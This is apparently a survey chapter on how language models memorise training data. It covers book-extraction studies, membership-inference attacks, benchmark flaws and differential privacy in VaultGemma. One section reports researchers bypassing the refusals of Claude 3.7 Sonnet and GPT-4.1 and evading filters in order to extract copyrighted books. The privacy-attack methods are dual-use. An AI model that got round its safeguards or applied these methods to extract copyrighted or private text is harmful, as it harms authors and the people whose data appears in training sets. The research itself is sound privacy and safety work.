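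These tests use the book's real text for every prompt, so they do not show that a model could write out the book on its own. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book with only minor differences, starting from the first few words and continuing from its own output, though the researchers had to prompt it to start each new chapter. Ma, Domingo and colleagues, in *Memorization*, similarly reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, using models from the Llama 3 70B family. They had mixed success with other books and could extract more from popular ones.

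Popular books probably appear more often in the training data, both as complete texts and as quotations on websites. Models from three companies had memorised the same two stretches of *Beloved*, each containing a famous quotation. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but only where Coates quotes widely copied texts such as the King James Bible. Extracting a few passages of a book therefore does not show that the developer trained the model on the book itself.

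However, popularity cannot explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 1 65B are similar in size and were both trained on Books3, but their coverage of Harry Potter differs greatly. Their developer may have trained Llama 3.1 with more passes over the text or more copies of it, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

### Memorised but not extractable

The 0.1% threshold is far above what a model reaches on unseen prose, so it misses passages the model has memorised less strongly. Cooper and colleagues lowered it by comparing each of four books with a newer one by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training. In two of the pairs, both books belonged to the same series and shared characters.

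The researchers first removed quotations of older text from the newer book. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which they compared with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already learned. They then scored every window of the newer book and used the highest score as the threshold for the older one. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B, rounded up to the next power of ten, were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

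| Book | Share memorised | Share at least 100,000 times above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | Almost none | Not reported |

In *Killer Instinct*, only one window scored above the threshold, so the method can find almost nothing even in a book that was in the training data.

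Unlike the conformal test, this comparison has no known false-positive rate. The threshold is the highest score in a single book, and another book by the same author might have scored higher. But a slightly higher threshold would change little, since most of the memorised text still exceeds a threshold 100,000 times higher. A more serious limitation is that the researchers removed quotations only from the newer books. If an older book quotes a famous text, its score may include words the model learned elsewhere.

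Much of this memorised text would take too many queries for an attacker to extract. Cooper and colleagues took 100,000 queries as a realistic budget and required a 95% chance of success, so the model must produce a passage with a probability of at least 0.00003 per query. By that standard, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% with up to five token edits allowed. A further 56.2% of the book is memorised but not extractable in exact form. The most weakly memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries.

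Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes two tests. Its score must be above the threshold set by unseen text, and some practical method must produce it within a stated number of queries. The second test depends on the method as well as the model, so a better search could move some of the 56.2% into the extractable group without any change to what the model has stored.

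The 68.5% figure is the better estimate of how much of the book the model holds information about, while the 12.3% figure better indicates how much someone could copy by repeated sampling. Quoting 68.5% as the risk of copying would exaggerate that risk more than fivefold.

### Books from production models

Products such as ChatGPT and Claude have safeguards that downloadable models lack. Ahmed and colleagues tested four production models in August and September 2025, using 13 books. They gave each model only a short opening from a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more until it refused, finished or reached a limit.

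Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. The researchers had to bypass safeguards that made Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refuse. They also adjusted some settings, including for Gemini, to avoid filters later in the process.

To avoid counting chance similarities, they counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

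| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The last two are out of copyright in the United States.

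Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less. None of the four models could continue *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel from 2012, well enough for the researchers to proceed. All four also failed, as expected, on a novel published in July 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote new scenes with the same characters and similar events. These may be relevant to copyright, but none of the output counted as extraction.

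A small percentage of a book can still be thousands of words. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% of the Harry Potter book, or about 3,200 words.

The figures do not rank the models by how much they have memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and mainly reported the run that recovered the most. Refusals also hid some memorised text. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more of several books when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, although this also gave the model more of the real text.

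The results look worse than they would for a typical book because Ahmed and colleagues mainly selected titles that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. They then found that other companies' models had memorised some of the same books, which is good evidence that memorisation of famous books is not peculiar to Meta's models. The results give little indication of how many books any of the four models could reproduce.

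The results may also not hold for later models, since companies change their training data and safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their findings on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. When that period ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### Average rates and famous books

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised all of *1984*, but its average extraction rate was about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. Memorisation varied widely between books, with a few memorised almost completely, some in part and most hardly at all. This is much closer to the model having memorised 1,200 of the 200,000 books completely and nothing of the rest than to its having memorised a few sentences of every book, although either could produce an average of 0.6%.

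The average is the right figure for estimating how much of a large collection a model could reproduce. It is a poor guide to any one book, because it combines *1984* with thousands of books like *Sandman Slim*. A test of one famous book shows that a model can store and reproduce an entire work, but not how often this happens.

The results for the 200 books contradict claims made by both sides in copyright cases. Companies have used low averages to describe memorisation as a rare fault, while authors suing them have argued that models contain copies of everything in their training data. The amount memorised varies even between books by the same author, which also makes it difficult to treat all authors alike in a single lawsuit.

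Neither figure is a good guide to the risk for private information. A leaked medical letter is unlikely to have as many copies online as *1984*, so the results for famous books probably exaggerate that risk. The Books3 average describes published books, which differ from letters in length, style and how widely they are quoted.

Of these tests, the ones on less popular books come closest to showing what a model keeps from text it has seen about once. *Sandman Slim* and *Killer Instinct* were in Llama 3.1's training data, and the researchers could extract almost nothing from either. Nobody outside Meta knows how many copies of each book the training data contained or how many times the model saw them. The results fit the controlled experiments on repetition, but they cannot show how many exposures the model needed to memorise the famous books.

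## How membership inference works

A model trained on *Sandman Slim* may be unable to reproduce the book but still predict its text slightly better than if it had not been trained on it. Membership attacks test for this difference. They can detect weaker memorisation than extraction can, but they reveal only whether a text was in the training data.

Knowing that a record was in the training data is sometimes enough to do harm. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient has the disease.

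### The membership game

Researchers define a successful attack through a game. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. A referee draws a training set at random from some population of examples and trains a model on it.
2. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the referee picks an example from the training set, and on tails a new example from the same population.
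3. The attacker receives the example, queries the model and guesses how the coin fell.

In experiments, researchers often flip a coin for every example before training, so that one model gives them many rounds of the game.

Because both kinds of example come from the same population, the attacker cannot win by noticing that members are older or cover different topics. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, show that in this game only access to the model can help. They measure success by the attacker's advantage:

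advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

An attacker who correctly flags 50% of members and wrongly flags 15% of non-members has an advantage of 0.35 and guesses right 67.5% of the time.

### Shadow models and the loss threshold

*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces membership inference to genomics, where Homer and others showed that an attacker could use the statistics published about a database to tell whether it contained a particular person's genome.

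Shokri and colleagues brought membership inference to machine learning. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target model, using data they had chosen themselves. Because they knew which examples each shadow model had trained on, they could train a classifier to distinguish its outputs on those examples from its outputs on others. They then applied this classifier to the target's outputs. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's commercial service and 74% on Amazon's.

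Yeom and colleagues found that a much simpler attack did almost as well. It makes one query and calls an example a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, such as the average training loss. On CIFAR-100, 87.4% of the images it flagged were members, compared with over 99% for the shadow-model attack.

The loss threshold works when a model overfits, meaning that it does better on its training data than on new data. Suppose that an image classifier mislabels 5% of its training images and 25% of new ones. An attacker who calls every correctly labelled image a member will flag 95% of members and 75% of non-members. The advantage is 0.20, exactly the gap between the two error rates. Yeom and colleagues proved a general version for any loss with an upper limit B:

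advantage = (average loss on new data − average loss on training data) ÷ B

Overfitting is therefore enough to make an attack possible, but it is not necessary. Yeom and colleagues also built a malicious training program that added extra images derived from each training image, with labels that depended on a secret key. An attacker with the key could identify nearly all the members, although the models lost less than five percentage points of accuracy. Some of these models performed almost equally well on training and test data.

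*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a strong relationship between the ratio of test loss to training loss and the success of a leading attack. A model that sees most of its data once has little chance to overfit, so a plain loss threshold should work poorly on pretrained models. The model can still have memorised a few examples well even when the average gap between test and training loss is small.

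### Why raw loss misleads

Because some texts are easy to predict even unseen, a threshold on raw loss flags easy non-members and misses difficult members.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Thresholding the loss predicted membership correctly for 60% of images. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, however, only 48% were members, slightly worse than guessing. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, so the attack could confidently rule images out but could not confidently identify members.

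The loss threshold did even worse on text. On a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 epochs on Wikipedia sentences, it was right 50.0% of the time. An attack that adjusted for the difficulty of each sentence was right 65.6% of the time, so the model had retained information about its training data that raw loss did not reveal.

### Correcting for difficulty

Most later attacks compare the loss with some estimate of how hard the text is to predict:

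| Score | Calculation | Estimate of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Loss ÷ compressed size of the text | How far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text |
| Neighbours | Loss − average loss on altered copies | The model's loss on nearly identical texts |
| Min-K% | Average log-probability of the k% least likely tokens | None, but it ignores the easy tokens |
| Min-K%++ | The same, after rescaling each token's log-probability | The spread of the model's predictions at that point |
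| Token diversity | Loss ÷ (number of different tokens ÷ total tokens) | How repetitive the text is |
| Reference model | Loss − reference model's loss | Another model's loss on the same text |

The compression score takes little compute to calculate, but a compression program mostly detects repeated strings, so the score does not reflect how easily a language model can predict a common idiom.

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced the neighbour score in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023). The score is a text's loss minus the average loss of slightly altered copies. They used a second language model to create 100 copies of each text, each with one word replaced by a plausible alternative. In the earlier example, training reduced the loss of "Ruth moved to Oslo." from 3.73 to 2.81. If the altered copy "Ruth moved to Bergen."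 has a loss of 3.73 both before and after training, the score falls from 0 to −0.92. The method assumes that the altered copies are as natural as the original. This assumption fails for a famous quotation, because any change makes the text less likely even if this particular copy was not in the training data.

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, based on the hypothesis that unseen text is more likely to contain a few very surprising words. With k set to 40%, the score for the Oslo sentence uses the two least likely of its five tokens. Before training these are "Ruth" and "Oslo", with an average log-probability of −6.21. Afterwards they are "Ruth" and "moved", with an average of −5.76. With k set to 20%, the score would use only "Ruth" and would not change. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% also tends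 to mistake unseen text for a member if it contains many common words.

Min-K%++ compares a word's probability with those of the other words the model could have predicted. A probability of 0.1 is low if another word has nearly all the rest, and high if thousands of words are plausible. The score therefore subtracts the average log-probability at that point from the word's own and divides the result by the standard deviation. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes this calculation, then proposes a variant based on the gap between the word and the model's top prediction.

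Context-aware attacks also use the order of the tokens. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, found that the average losses of members and non-members differed over the first 100 tokens but largely overlapped over the last 100, where the model had plenty of context for both. In their example, the loss also fell faster over the course of a member than a non-member. Their attack combines how fast the loss falls with other signals, including token diversity.

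A reference model gives the most direct estimate of difficulty if its training data resembles the target's. When Mattern and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2, the attack identified 18.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% with a reference model trained on the same kind of news summaries, but only 4.9% with one trained on summaries from other news categories. Suitable data is particularly hard to find for pretrained models, because most developers keep their training data secret.

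### The likelihood-ratio attack

Subtracting one reference loss still treats all texts alike in another respect. Training on a text may lower its loss a lot or hardly at all, and the loss may vary from one training run to the next. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues developed, estimates these differences for each text:

1. Train many reference models, half with the text in their training data and half without it.
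2. Record each model's score on the text, and fit one normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores of each half.
3. Compute the target model's score and compare its probability density under the two curves.

LiRA = density of the target's score among models trained with the text ÷ density among models trained without it

A ratio above 1 favours membership. Statistical theory shows that, for any fixed false-positive rate, the best possible test sets a threshold on a likelihood ratio. LiRA approximates that test, because it reduces each model to a single score and assumes that the scores follow bell curves.

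Suppose that the target's loss on a text is 2.1. The reference models average 2.0 with the text and 2.3 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. The loss is one standard deviation from the first average and two from the second, so

LiRA = e^(−1²/2) ÷ e^(−2²/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5

The same loss can mean something quite different for other texts:

| Average loss with the text | Average loss without it | LiRA if the target's loss is 2.1 |
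|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.01 |
| 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.84 |

In the last row, training on the text changes the loss so little that the loss is unlikely to be strong evidence for or against membership. Using more reference models would give more precise estimates of the two curves but would not reduce their overlap.

A ratio of 4.5 gives an 82% chance that the text is a member if members and non-members are equally common. If 0.2% of texts are members, as discussed earlier, the chance is 0.9%.

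The full attack requires training new reference models for every batch of texts the attacker wants to test. An "offline" version needs less computation because it uses only models trained without the text. It measures how unusual the target model's score on the text would be if the text were not in its training data. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the offline version's true-positive rate was at most a fifth lower than the full attack's at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

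Even so, LiRA takes an enormous amount of computation for language models. To test it, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained over 4,000 models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with 128 reference models mentioned at the start. Going from one reference model to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. They also tested RMIA, an attack designed to need fewer reference models. It divides the target's score on a text by the reference models' average score, then counts how often this ratio is higher than the ratios for other texts. RMIA did better than LiRA with 4 to 8 reference models, and LiRA did better with large numbers of them.

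### Why low false-positive rates matter

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy.

Real attacks differ in the same way. These are results for CIFAR-10:

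| Attack | Share of guesses that are right | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Attack by Long and others, which makes confident guesses only about unusual images | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The loss threshold has higher average accuracy than the attack by Long and others, but only the latter can identify any members with confidence. The AUC can also be misleading, because over half of it can come from false-positive rates above 50%, which no practical attacker would accept.

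Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. Measuring such low rates requires many non-members, as the conformal test does.

### What would rule the attack out

A failed attack does not show that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Differential privacy provides a limit that applies to every attack, including those nobody has invented. It is a property of the training procedure, which must include some randomness. For any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set of possible models, it requires that

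P(the model is in the set, with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(the model is in the set, without it) + δ

Here ε limits how much one example can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Now let the set contain every model that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

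true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can find at most 7.4% of members, and one with a rate of 0.1% at most 0.74%. The guarantee is much weaker at high false-positive rates. At 12%, an attack could find up to 88% of members. These are limits for an ideal attacker, and real attacks may do far worse.

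The usual way to train a language model with differential privacy is to compute a separate update for each example at every training step, shorten any update above a fixed length, add the updates together and then add random noise. Shortening limits the influence of any one example, and the noise hides what remains. Large batches help because the same noise is smaller relative to the combined update.

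### VaultGemma

Google used this method for the whole of pretraining in VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε as at most 2 and δ as at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained the model on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Gemma 2, which lacked this protection. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, which is over 100 times as many tokens as in a batch of Olmo 3's pretraining.

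Developers more commonly apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. According to the report, this gives a false sense of security because it does not protect text the model memorised in pretraining.

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". The formal guarantee is looser, since including the sequence could make a particular answer up to 7.4 times as likely. The model can generally provide a fact that appears in many sequences.

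Google tested a model trained with differential privacy for discoverable extraction, using about a million training samples and the usual 50-token prompts and continuations. None of the model's continuations matched the training text exactly or within a 10% edit distance. The same kind of test detected memorisation in all the Gemma models trained without differential privacy, so the result is good evidence that differential privacy reduced memorisation of typical training text.

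#### Repeated text

The guarantee is weaker for text that appears in several sequences, because it treats each copy as a separate example. Google's mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though usually fewer than three. With ε at 2 for one sequence, the limit for several grows quickly:

| Sequences containing the text | Effective ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
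|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | Over 99% |

Repeated epochs and duplicate copies have similar effects on memorisation in ordinary training, but the guarantee covers them differently. It already accounts for the run drawing each sequence about four times on average. It does not account for further copies elsewhere in the data, or for a long document that spans several sequences.

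In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 sequences that appear at least five times in the Pile. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. Differential privacy may account for much of the difference, but Gemma 2 is also larger and Llama had different training data.

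Diwan and colleagues did not test matched non-members, so some of the 7.6% may reflect predictable text. But predictability does not easily explain at least one case, in which VaultGemma was given the first half of a hash (a string of effectively random characters) and produced the second half. This does not contradict VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which gives little protection to text repeated as often as this hash was in the training data.

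#### The cost in quality

VaultGemma performs roughly as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. These are its scores on three standard tests, in per cent:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

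VaultGemma also makes more factual errors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of text that models generated from Wikipedia material. VaultGemma averaged 22.0, compared with 26.6 for Gemma 3 1B and 28.7 for Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's training mixture but has twice as many parameters.

The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is larger on general knowledge than on the other two tests in the table. Feldman's rare-case argument would predict this, because a training method that limits the influence of each example also limits what a model can learn from a fact that appears only once. However, Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate this effect.

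## How well membership inference works on pretrained models

The membership attacks first tested on pretrained language models barely beat guessing when the members and non-members are comparable texts. The first tests reported AUCs of around 0.8 because the texts researchers chose as members and non-members differed in ways other than membership. Stronger attacks do better, but still can't reliably tell whether a model trained on a particular text once or not at all.

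### Benchmarks solved without the model

A fair test compares members with non-members from the same population. Most developers don't publish their training data or set aside comparable texts, so many researchers relied on dates to separate the two groups. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, uses Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. If a model was trained between those dates, its training data probably includes the first group and cannot include the second. Min-K%++ reached an AUC of 0.84 on this benchmark.

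Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested membership inference methods that don't use the model. Their simplest method finds every date in a text and classifies the text as a member if all the dates fall before 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. They then trained a classifier on the words in 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest, where it identified 94.7% of members.

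They repeated the exercise on seven other benchmarks and beat the best published attack on each. These are five of the eight:

| Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from after the start of 2023 | True-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
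| Wikipedia pages from before March 2020 | Pages created after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Scientific papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | True-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The method in the fourth row used only the publication years of the works each paper cited. A paper that cites nothing from 2022 or later is probably old, and every old paper in this benchmark is a member.

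The last row comes from a benchmark whose designers tried to avoid the problem by using neighbouring months. But topics change enough in a month for the papers to differ. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a conference with a deadline that month.

The word classifier was trained on texts already labelled as members or non-members, an advantage real attackers lack. The criticism still holds because the classifier tests the benchmark, not the model. If words alone can separate the two groups, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence that the model memorised anything. The published attacks may still have detected some memorisation, but these benchmarks cannot show how much.

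### The same attacks on comparable texts

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five attacks on the Pythia models, using the deduplicated version of the Pile. The Pile has its own test set, which comes from the same sources and period as the training set but which the models never saw. For comparison, the researchers also ran the attacks with newer Wikipedia pages as the non-members. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

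| Attack | Wikipedia pages from the same period | Non-members created from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbours | 0.520 | 0.626 |

Both columns use the same model and attacks, so the whole difference comes from the choice of non-members. Das and colleagues matched the best score in the right-hand column, 0.796, without using a model.

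Duan and colleagues tested six other sources, including web pages, medical papers and mathematics problems. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on five of them, but AUCs reached 0.72 on the sixth, computer code. Scores on most sources rose slightly with model size, which fits the evidence that larger models memorise more.

Membership inference is difficult partly because documents outside the training set contain a lot of text that also appears in it. Duan and colleagues measured the share of seven-word sequences in each non-member that also appeared in the training set. The average was over 30% for Wikipedia and 77% for code, but only 13.9% for the newer Wikipedia pages. When they kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of the plain loss attack on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, and the best score on code rose from 0.69 to 0.91. These higher scores are no more meaningful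 than those on the dated benchmarks, because the remaining non-members are no longer typical of their source.

The attacks also depend heavily on exact wording. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each member text with a random one. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, the reference-model attack flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts. The random token raises the loss so much that the attack scores the altered text as less likely to be a member than ordinary unseen text. An author who tests a slightly different edition of a book could therefore get a negative result even if the model had trained on nearly all the same words.

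Newer attacks face the same obstacles. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes one such attack, but still cites the scale of the training data and the overlap between members and non-members as reasons the signal is hard to isolate.

### A much stronger attack

All five of those attacks take little compute, so they may have failed only because they are weak. The reference-model attack was at a particular disadvantage because large web datasets overlap, so an off-the-shelf reference model has probably trained on many of the same documents as the target.

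In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained thousands of reference models so that they could run the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the target models for one epoch on text from C4, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Members and non-members came from the same pool, so differences in date could not reveal which texts were members.

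LiRA clearly beat random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. The AUC was 0.678 for the model with 140 million parameters, which was trained on about 7 million documents.

Attack success rose and then fell as the amount of training data grew. When models of the same 140-million-parameter design were trained for a single epoch, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about 1 million documents and was below 0.7 for very small and very large datasets. Duan and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they attacked successive checkpoints of Pythia, using recently seen texts as the members each time. They suggest that a model predicts everything badly at the very start of training, then overfits while it has seen little data, and later generalises better.

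When the dataset was fixed at about 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently easier to attack. This pattern disappeared when the data grew in proportion to the model, as it did in the main experiment. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference, with AUCs between 0.660 and 0.676.

### Decisions that change between training runs

An AUC describes the average over many texts. To see how reliable the attack is for a single text, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained 127 models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same set of about 500,000 documents, changing only their order. They attacked all of the models with the same set of reference models. The AUC hardly varied, at 0.752 ± 0.007.

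The decisions about individual texts varied much more. The researchers measured this with a flip rate, the chance that the attack reaches different conclusions about a text on two of the models:

flip rate = 2 × m × (127 − m) ÷ (127 × 126)

where m is the number of models on which the attack calls the text a member. A rate of 0 means that the decision is always the same, and a rate of about 0.5 means that it is no more consistent than a coin flip. At a false-positive rate of 2%, 18.4% of members had decisions that a statistical test could not distinguish from coin flips. For these texts, between about 41% and 59% of the models gave the answer "member". Only 0.03% of non-members were this unstable.

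The order of the training data probably explains some of this. Texts seen near the end of training were easier to identify, so the same text could be easier to identify in one model than in another that saw it earlier. Longer texts also tended to be easier to identify.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's decisions on about 15% of the members it correctly identified were no more consistent across the models than coin flips. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues argue that such a correct answer is not reliable evidence about the text, because it depends on random details of training. That seems too strict for a positive result, since unseen texts rarely cross the threshold on any of the models. The instability is a better reason to distrust a negative result, because the attack might well have identified the same text if the training data had come in a different order.

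### Repeated text and further epochs

More passes over the data make membership much easier to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained one model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 after one pass and 0.744 after two. In a longer experiment, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one epoch to 0.797 after ten.

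The starting score of 0.573 is well below the 0.678 reported earlier for a model of the same size after one epoch. The researchers attribute the difference to different learning rates and variation between runs, so the change within each experiment is more informative than the scores themselves. The first experiment also varies two things at once, because halving the dataset leaves the model more capacity for each text. The improvement did not always hold at very low false-positive rates, where the attack sometimes identified fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones.

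Duan and colleagues found the same trend with simpler attacks. They tested models that other researchers had trained on parts of C4 for different numbers of epochs, and the AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of epochs.

The Hubble models give cleaner evidence about repetition, because chance alone decided how often each inserted text appeared. Wei and colleagues ran several attacks on them, of which Min-K%++ was generally the most effective. These are its AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, with inserted texts as the members and texts that were never inserted as the non-members:

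| Text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from less popular books | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.813 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| Biographies | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.892 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| Questions from a general-knowledge test | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

When a text appears once in the training data, the best attack is only slightly better than guessing. The choice of attack matters most at four copies, where Min-K%++ scored 0.731 on the test questions and plain loss scored 0.628. By 64 copies the choice hardly matters. At 256 copies, plain loss separated members from non-members perfectly, and Min-K%++ unexpectedly did slightly worse.

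Removing duplicates from C4 made no significant difference to LiRA's results. This is consistent with the Hubble experiment because only about 3% of C4's documents have a near-duplicate, and removing so few can barely change an average over the whole dataset.

### A scaling law for membership

Morris and colleagues tried to predict membership results from the size of the model and its dataset. They used a plain loss threshold and measured success by the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of flagged texts that are members, and the share of members that the attack flags. In their tests, random guessing scores 0.5. They fitted this formula to small models trained on deduplicated web text:

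F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (data ÷ capacity − 33.14)))

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. As the dataset grows, σ falls towards 0 and the predicted score falls towards 0.5.

The published formula gives the ratio as capacity ÷ data, which is almost certainly a misprint for data ÷ capacity. In the published form, the predicted score would rise to about 1.0 as the dataset grew, but Morris and colleagues state that it falls to 0.5. With data ÷ capacity, scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 require ratios of about 107, 48 and 12. The dataset sizes the researchers calculated for those scores are in almost the same proportions.

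To check the predictions, they trained two larger models on datasets of those sizes. The third column converts the sizes to tokens per parameter, at 64 tokens for each sequence:

| Parameters | Training sequences | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.959 |
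| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.980 |

The law predicts the overall shape of the curve correctly. It is least accurate in the middle, where the curve is steepest, and its worst prediction is about nine points too high. Three of the six predictions are off by about three points or more, although Morris and colleagues describe them as generally within 1.5 points.

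The prediction for current models does not depend on that accuracy, because the attack is already close to guessing at seven tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has 1,875 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues conclude that loss-based membership inference is not possible for an average text from such a dataset.

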